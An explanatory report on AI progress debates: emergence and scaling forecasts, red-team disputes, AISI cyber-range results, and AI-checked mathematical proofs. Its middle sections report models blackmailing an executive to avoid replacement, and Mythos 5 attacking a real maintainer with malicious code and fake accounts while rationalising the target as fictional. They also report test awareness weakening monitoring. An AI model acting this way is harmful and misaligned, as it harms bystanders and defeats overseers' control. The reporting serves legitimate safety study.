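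Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability each model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. These questions have one-letter answers, so the threshold can't be explained by a scoring rule that requires several tokens in a row to be correct. But scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once models had passed the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that text in that way.

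*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on an artificial task, where models of different sizes mostly gained the same ability at about the same loss. This suggests size matters mainly because larger models reach a low loss sooner.

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size, which can create another kind of jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that learned to add numbers longer than any they had trained on and those that did not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

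Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability, and a 9% chance of seeing the reverse, in which the larger model seems to have lost the ability.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. The researchers found the same split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on multiple-choice questions. One group of the retrained models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while a model three times as large learned it every time. Zhao and colleagues write that their results challenge "the narratives of both the emergence and mirage camps". Each model either learns the skill or doesn't, as the emergence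 camp held, but the skill doesn't appear at a particular size.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They followed models through training on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply. This jump came at a different moment in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It happened as the network learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

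This is the best evidence that some jumps are real, since it involves one token, a continuous measure and a mechanism. However, the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the jumps happened during training rather than between model sizes.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Whether a change is abrupt is a separate question from whether it is predictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the 2023 paper, later helped to investigate why test scores are so hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on multiple-choice tests. For about 90% of the questions in one science test, the probability that a model gave to the right answer closely tracked the computing power used to train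 it. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options on offer, the result closely tracked computing power for only about 40% of the questions.

The reason is that a model can assign more probability to the right answer and to a wrong one at the same time. If the right answer's probability rises from 1% to 2% while a wrong option's rises from 0.5% to 4%, the right answer's share of their combined probability falls from two-thirds to one-third. The researchers also tried the Brier score, a continuous measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it did not make the scores predictable. This finding weakens the assurance that people will be able to predict new abilities, and it comes from the researchers whose work had inspired that assurance.

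*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Sudden breakthroughs were only one of the irregular patterns. On some tests larger models did worse, and on others there was no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concluded that choosing the measure carefully can reduce this irregularity but not eliminate it.

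Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) had more success. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fitted a simple curve to 12 benchmarks and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Their average error was about 2 percentage points. But they fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, which is easier than forecasting when it will appear.

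In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make such forecasts, including for tests it had never seen. Its average error across 66 tests was also about 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But an average can hide the cases that worry people. Missing a 60-point jump on one of the 66 tests would raise the average error by less than a point.

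A company can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once. Zhao's results also suggest that, for this reason, even a company that knew the odds of its model learning a particular skill would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it had.

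## Disputes over red-team findings

Developers and outside evaluators test finished models for harmful behaviour as well as new skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers testing for harmful behaviour much harder. An aligned model reliably acts as intended and keeps to the limits people set for it. An alignment test must determine whether a model, in AISI's words, "actually will misbehave" when it gets the chance, whereas a capability test only has to show what the model can do.

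Testers usually build a scenario in which misbehaviour is likely, because waiting for it in ordinary use would take too long and might hurt someone. Such a scenario can prove that a behaviour is possible, but how often it occurs there is a poor guide to how often it occurs elsewhere. Worried readers tend to quote the rate of misbehaviour, while sceptics tend to describe the scenario. The developer often runs the tests itself, so readers can suspect it of hiding a danger to protect sales or exaggerating one to make its product sound powerful.

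### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several developers worked at fictional companies. According to the highlights reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models could send emails and read sensitive information, and the companies had given them only harmless business goals. The researchers then had the company either plan to replace the model or change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. In the best-known scenario, the model came across emails showing that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair.

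Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called an earlier version of the blackmail story, from Anthropic's safety document for Claude 4, one of that document's "most entertaining details". Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, put the highest figure in the headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. That figure was the rate for the worst-scoring models in one scenario, but a hurried reader could take it for how often AI systems blackmail people.

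David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought the researchers had steered the result and complained that they "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get their headline, according to Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its report that the scenarios were artificial and that the researchers had kept revising them to make Claude models more likely to do harm. It also said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

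Suppose researchers write 200 versions of a scenario, and a model resorts to blackmail 96% of the time in one version and never in the other 199. Its average rate across all 200 is about 0.5%. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions.

A single success is also weaker evidence against a model when the tester has made more attempts, because a tester who keeps going long enough will find something in almost any model. Suppose that 1 in 100 scenarios would trigger blackmail in a badly behaved model and 1 in 1,000 would trigger it in a well-behaved one. A tester who tries 200 scenarios at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one trigger in the bad model and an 18% chance in the good one, so a success is almost 5 times as likely in the bad model. After 2,000 attempts, the chances are nearly 100% and 86%, and a success is only about 1.2 times as likely in the bad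 model.

Other results are harder to attribute to steering. The researchers had tuned the scenarios on Claude models, yet several models from other companies blackmailed about 80% of the time. The research group LawAI describes a variant in which nobody threatened the model. A competitor asked for confidential plans, and the researchers made clear that the model would not suffer for refusing or benefit from agreeing. Leaking the plans would serve only the goal the company had originally given the model. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time.

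The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction, though the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached.

Researchers at AISI made a more careful criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers saw human traits too readily in their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urged people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. In one of the ape projects,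 the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made.

The comparison raises the useful question of how much of the behaviour in the blackmail tests came from the researchers, who provided the secret, the threat and very few other options. The word "blackmail" also implies intention, which a threatening email alone can't establish. But the email would harm the person who received it whether or not there was any intention behind it, and Summerfield and colleagues were asking for better research on scheming, not less.

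*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on LessWrong, replies to critics such as Sacks that the tests were never meant to show how models typically behave. It defends them as a way to find out whether a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, and suggests measuring how long it takes people to elicit it. Readers would have been less divided if the headlines had shown how hard the behaviour was to elicit, by giving the number of versions the researchers tried and the blackmail rate in each. Sacks would then have had little to expose, and Fortune's readers would have known what the 96% referred to.

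### Mythos Preview as a warning or as marketing

The dispute in April 2026 was about whether Anthropic had exaggerated a model's capabilities, whereas Sacks accused researchers of exaggerating how a model would behave. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, said the model was too powerful for general release, and formed a coalition with large technology companies to deal with the security risks. Some people took the announcement as a warning, and others saw it as unusually effective marketing.

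The two readings are compatible, since a company can profit from a true warning. A test could check Anthropic's claim, though not its motives. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, governments wanted independent verification, and AISI was well placed to provide it because it had run the same hacking tests on models since 2023. AISI sells no models, but it relies on companies for early access to theirs.

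AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of its expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker must complete many steps in sequence. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

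The institute wrote in the same post that the simulated networks had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real companies often have, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Each side found support for its view in the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the evaluation as a warning, though the word "unprecedented" doesn't appear in the institute's post. Tom Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site DIGIT, led with the lack of defenders in the evaluation and concluded that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" model was a fundamental threat. Jowers (2026), writing for Airbus Protect, which sells security advice, told security architects in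 *Mythos or mirage* to "look past the marketing". Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the evaluation supported Anthropic's claims that the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

Quinn's main point was accurate, but a caption above his article went further and described the model as struggling with complex, real-world attack chains. AISI had not tested it on real-world systems, so the results could not show that it struggled with them. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. Willison's reading was a little too generous to the model. AISI tested only whether it could find weaknesses planted in an exercise, which is related to finding unknown flaws in widely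 used software but is not the same task. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, included both the result and its main limit.

Later results answered some of the sceptics' objections:

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
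| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The May figures come from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three takeovers to six could easily be luck, since each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the results also included the first success on Cooling Tower. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5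 then beat the faster trend, and nobody could yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The institute's 1 December result on Zero Energy, its hardest network, matters most to the argument about weak defences. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both newer OpenAI models took it over without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168 a run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute thought this supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. But the models' safeguards were off, a setup error had given them more initial access than the institute intended, and there were still no active defenders.

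Anyone who dismissed the April result because the network was too easy should therefore have changed their view by December, but the objection that nobody was defending the network still stands. Testing the same model on the same network, with and without people defending it, would have settled more of the April argument than any of the scores did. AISI wrote in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

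### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers leaving its systems during a test in which models were trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, models had taken action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept the code. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

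Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off their cyber safeguards, and had not told the models to stay offline. An alarmed reader could say that an AI system had deceived and attacked a stranger without anyone asking it to. A sceptic could say that the institute had asked a model to hack, removed the protections, and then reported that it hacked. Gebru and Bender had blamed that summer's company incidents on poor security, and the institute's later decision to stop enabling internet access by default gave their argument some support.

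Both readings depend on whether the model treated the maintainer as real or fictional. Hacking exercises often include invented companies and people, and Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas". If it attacked only because it mistook a real person for a fictional one, a clearer briefing might fix the problem. When the institute disclosed the incident in August, its researchers didn't yet know how far the model had treated the situation as fictional. According to The Record, they asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

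The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This language is harsher than many readers would expect from the company that sells the model, and it deserves some extra weight because it goes against Anthropic's own interest.

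The institute's study went further towards finding the cause. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the progress summary that Mythos 5 had written just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no connection to the outside world or asked it questions about the maintainer.

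With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. If a mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Worried readers will focus on those 3 runs, and calmer readers on the 22 in which a plain instruction worked.

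Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for just three of the models, including Mythos 5.

### Whether a model can have motivated reasoning

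Järviniemi and colleagues describe what they saw as a form of "motivated reasoning" (their quotation marks). For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI character planted by the testers. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let it continue.

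This is the kind of label that Summerfield and colleagues warned about. The evidence for it is better than an anecdote because the researchers compared several models and varied the information they gave them. But they knew the maintainer was real when they decided which arguments were invalid. Weak arguments are easier to overlook when they support the right answer, which could partly explain why all the bad arguments supported the same conclusion. Judges who didn't know the answer could have checked whether the researchers held both sides to the same standard. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the training.

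The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Six tried at least once, so the attack was not a one-off. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

A low score here can have several causes. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles for stopping, so its score of zero may reflect a lack of ability. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. That sounds more reassuring, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

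GPT-6 Astra's score of 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting back were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while attacking a real person. That advice is sensible for deciding whether to worry, but it doesn't make the 32% a forecast of how Astra would behave outside the test.

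The institute's researchers wrote that they couldn't confidently attribute the newer models' good behaviour to better alignment, but they did not rule it out. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates their position by presenting the institute and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of tests explains the behaviour.

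Readers would have disagreed less about the incident if they had known whether telling Mythos 5 the truth about the maintainer would have stopped it, but nobody knew that until October. Resolving the argument about newer models would require knowing how often they attack in runs where they show no sign of suspecting a test. Even that would leave some doubt, because a model may not write down everything that affects what it does.

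### Accepting the conclusion and doubting the reasons

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* neither fully accepts nor fully rejects it. The *Risk Report*, which covers models including Mythos 5, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It relies on a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably catch or limit most of the harm.

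In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

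Two readers can give the same estimate of a risk for different reasons, and their estimates can then diverge when a more capable model arrives. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the chance that a model is badly misaligned multiplied by the chance that it could then do enormous harm. One reader trusts the model's training and puts these chances at 1% and 50%. The other trusts the limits on the model's abilities and puts them at 50% and 1%, so both estimate the risk at 0.5%. If the next model is capable enough that both raise the second figure to 80%, the first reader's estimate rises to 0.8% and the second reader's to 40%. Someone who read only a headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would not see this difference.

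The institute's findings on Mythos 5 support METR's doubts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, its automated monitoring would probably have missed the model's behaviour, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

METR's independence was limited because its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. A veto should make readers more suspicious of praise than of criticism, since a company has little reason to block a favourable review. This review contained enough criticism that a company determined to protect its image would probably have blocked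 it. METR expected different terms for later work, as evaluators began to work inside AI companies.

METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion in November, with much more access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

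Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have followed every step of the argument correctly and still been overconfident in the safeguards.

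## Forecasts and proofs that can be checked

A claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk in July 2026 is hard to check even afterwards, because a summer without a catastrophe is consistent with both a small risk and a fairly large one. A forecast of a test score is easier to check, because anyone can compare it with the actual score when the date arrives.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Its 169 participants were either experts on one of these subjects or superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

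| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Models' score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Models' score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Models' score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. One miss proves little, since someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. But both the experts and the superforecasters thought all four results unlikely, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further from the outcome every time. The Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which is too high because faster progress than expected would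 have produced all four.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

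The organisers also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The Olympiad result is therefore not evidence that people who fear extinction judge that risk better than superforecasters who failed to predict the result.

### Todd's scores for 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though Todd thinks only slightly. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

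Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best model would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, but even that scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

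On the wider economy, most forecasters were right. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters expected more from 2025 than Todd expected from 2026. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a hacking benchmark (62% against an actual 82%), and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). The errors still tend to underestimate AI, but people who followed the field closely enough could get some forecasts right.

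### Whether anyone revised their views

Scoring a forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster learned from it, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20% on the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

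In mathematics, people seem to have revised their forecasts too little. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with $1 million prizes. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, in September 2026 and released hundreds of other solutions in October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, as saying that in mid-November forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. The proof came a week later. This isn't conclusive, because a forecast centred on 2035 allows some chance of a proof in 2026, but those forecasters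 had just seen a comparable problem solved decades before the researchers' median date.

Some people have said that they were surprised. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, introduced Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), which describes mathematicians routinely using AI to check their own papers by computer, by writing that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024. Others had learned to expect surprises. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that a dinner guest asked him, on the eve of the Riemann announcement, whether such a proof was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

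### From a false claim to real proofs

A year earlier, sceptics had good reason to distrust this kind of news. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten. Weil deleted the post.

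Seven months later OpenAI announced another result on an Erdős problem, and this one was new. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. After October's mistake it made sense to wait for their verdict, but that mistake is a poor reason to keep doubting a proof they have verified.

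Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and he released about 17 million lines of computer code but no readable paper.

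### What a proof checker verifies

The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's basic rules or from something already proved, and a single invalid step makes the check fail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are far too many. Readers can therefore run the check without trusting Anthropic, which is rarely possible with a benchmark score.

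The kernel doesn't check whether the statement in the code is the one that mathematicians care about. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean seem to express this, but the statement in the code is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero.

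Buzzard proposes four questions before trusting AI-written Lean code: whether its statement matches the theorem, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves the intended statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean, which has had at least one. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 fail on the first question because the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The code for one paper, a claimed resolution of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

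The Riemann proof passed on all four counts within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, given the usual axioms of set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

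Other statements are harder to check. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. A result described as "checked in Lean" can therefore warrant anything from moderate confidence to near certainty.

A checker also does not show who found a proof first. It would have accepted the solutions that GPT-5 found in old papers in October 2025, provided those papers were correct. Bloom's objection was about credit, and only someone who knew the literature could have raised it.

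### The argument moves to credit, understanding and harm

Even before the Riemann proof, mathematicians had begun to argue about issues other than AI's capabilities. On 11 September, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is only a means to understanding, and rushed announcements leave no time to explain the new ideas or credit earlier work. They fear that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another and to students. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed.

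Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of this but wouldn't sign the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argues that some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, while for others it is the reverse, and that neither temperament is wrong. His testimony about capabilities is unusually credible because it goes against his own interest. His group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then learned to prove theorems without such insights, faster than the group expected, which removed one of the main reasons for its work.

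The sharper replies were about the profession's consistency. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Pachter similarly doubts that the profession has nurtured students and ideas as carefully as the signatories claim.

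Forty-two other mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, used the same results in a September letter warning the society's president about the existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, answers readers who suspect company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed of development for themselves. That is a good answer about speed in mathematics, but it gives mathematicians no special authority on whether AI could cause human extinction.

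The camps divided over the Riemann proof in much the same way, though neither disputed that it was correct. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work throughout and that it didn't mean human-level AI had arrived. Both points are fair, but AI doesn't always need an expert guide to produce mathematical results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Marcus also called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages, a figure he took from Alpöge. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the true length was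 about 60,000 pages, though a proof of that length is still inelegant.

Yudkowsky read the proof as a warning. He argued that the methods should work on any task with a definite test, and that making AI better at building AI is such a task. The second claim is the weakest step in his argument, because Lean can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, while much of AI research depends on slow experiments and on judging which questions are worth asking, where METR and Epoch AI still found the models weak in November.

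Aaronson's title refers to "stochastic parrots", a dismissive phrase from 2021 for language models. He was joking, but many people on social media scolded him for belittling a system that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. They apparently took the phrase as a sign of which camp he belonged to.

### Shifting the criterion or correcting it

The timing of the Fields medallists' declaration invites suspicion. Mathematicians had for generations treated famous problems as the supreme test. The declaration called them a mere proxy, and it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest, as Joseph Howlett noted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

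People sometimes say that AI can't do something and then, once AI does it, decide that it never mattered. They can also discover that a test worked only under conditions that have changed. The signatories write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". This was nearly true for human mathematicians, because they had to find ideas they could hold in their heads and explain to others. A 60,000-page proof can solve a problem without providing such ideas. The signatories also concede the capability in their opening lines, so they had no denial of it to defend.

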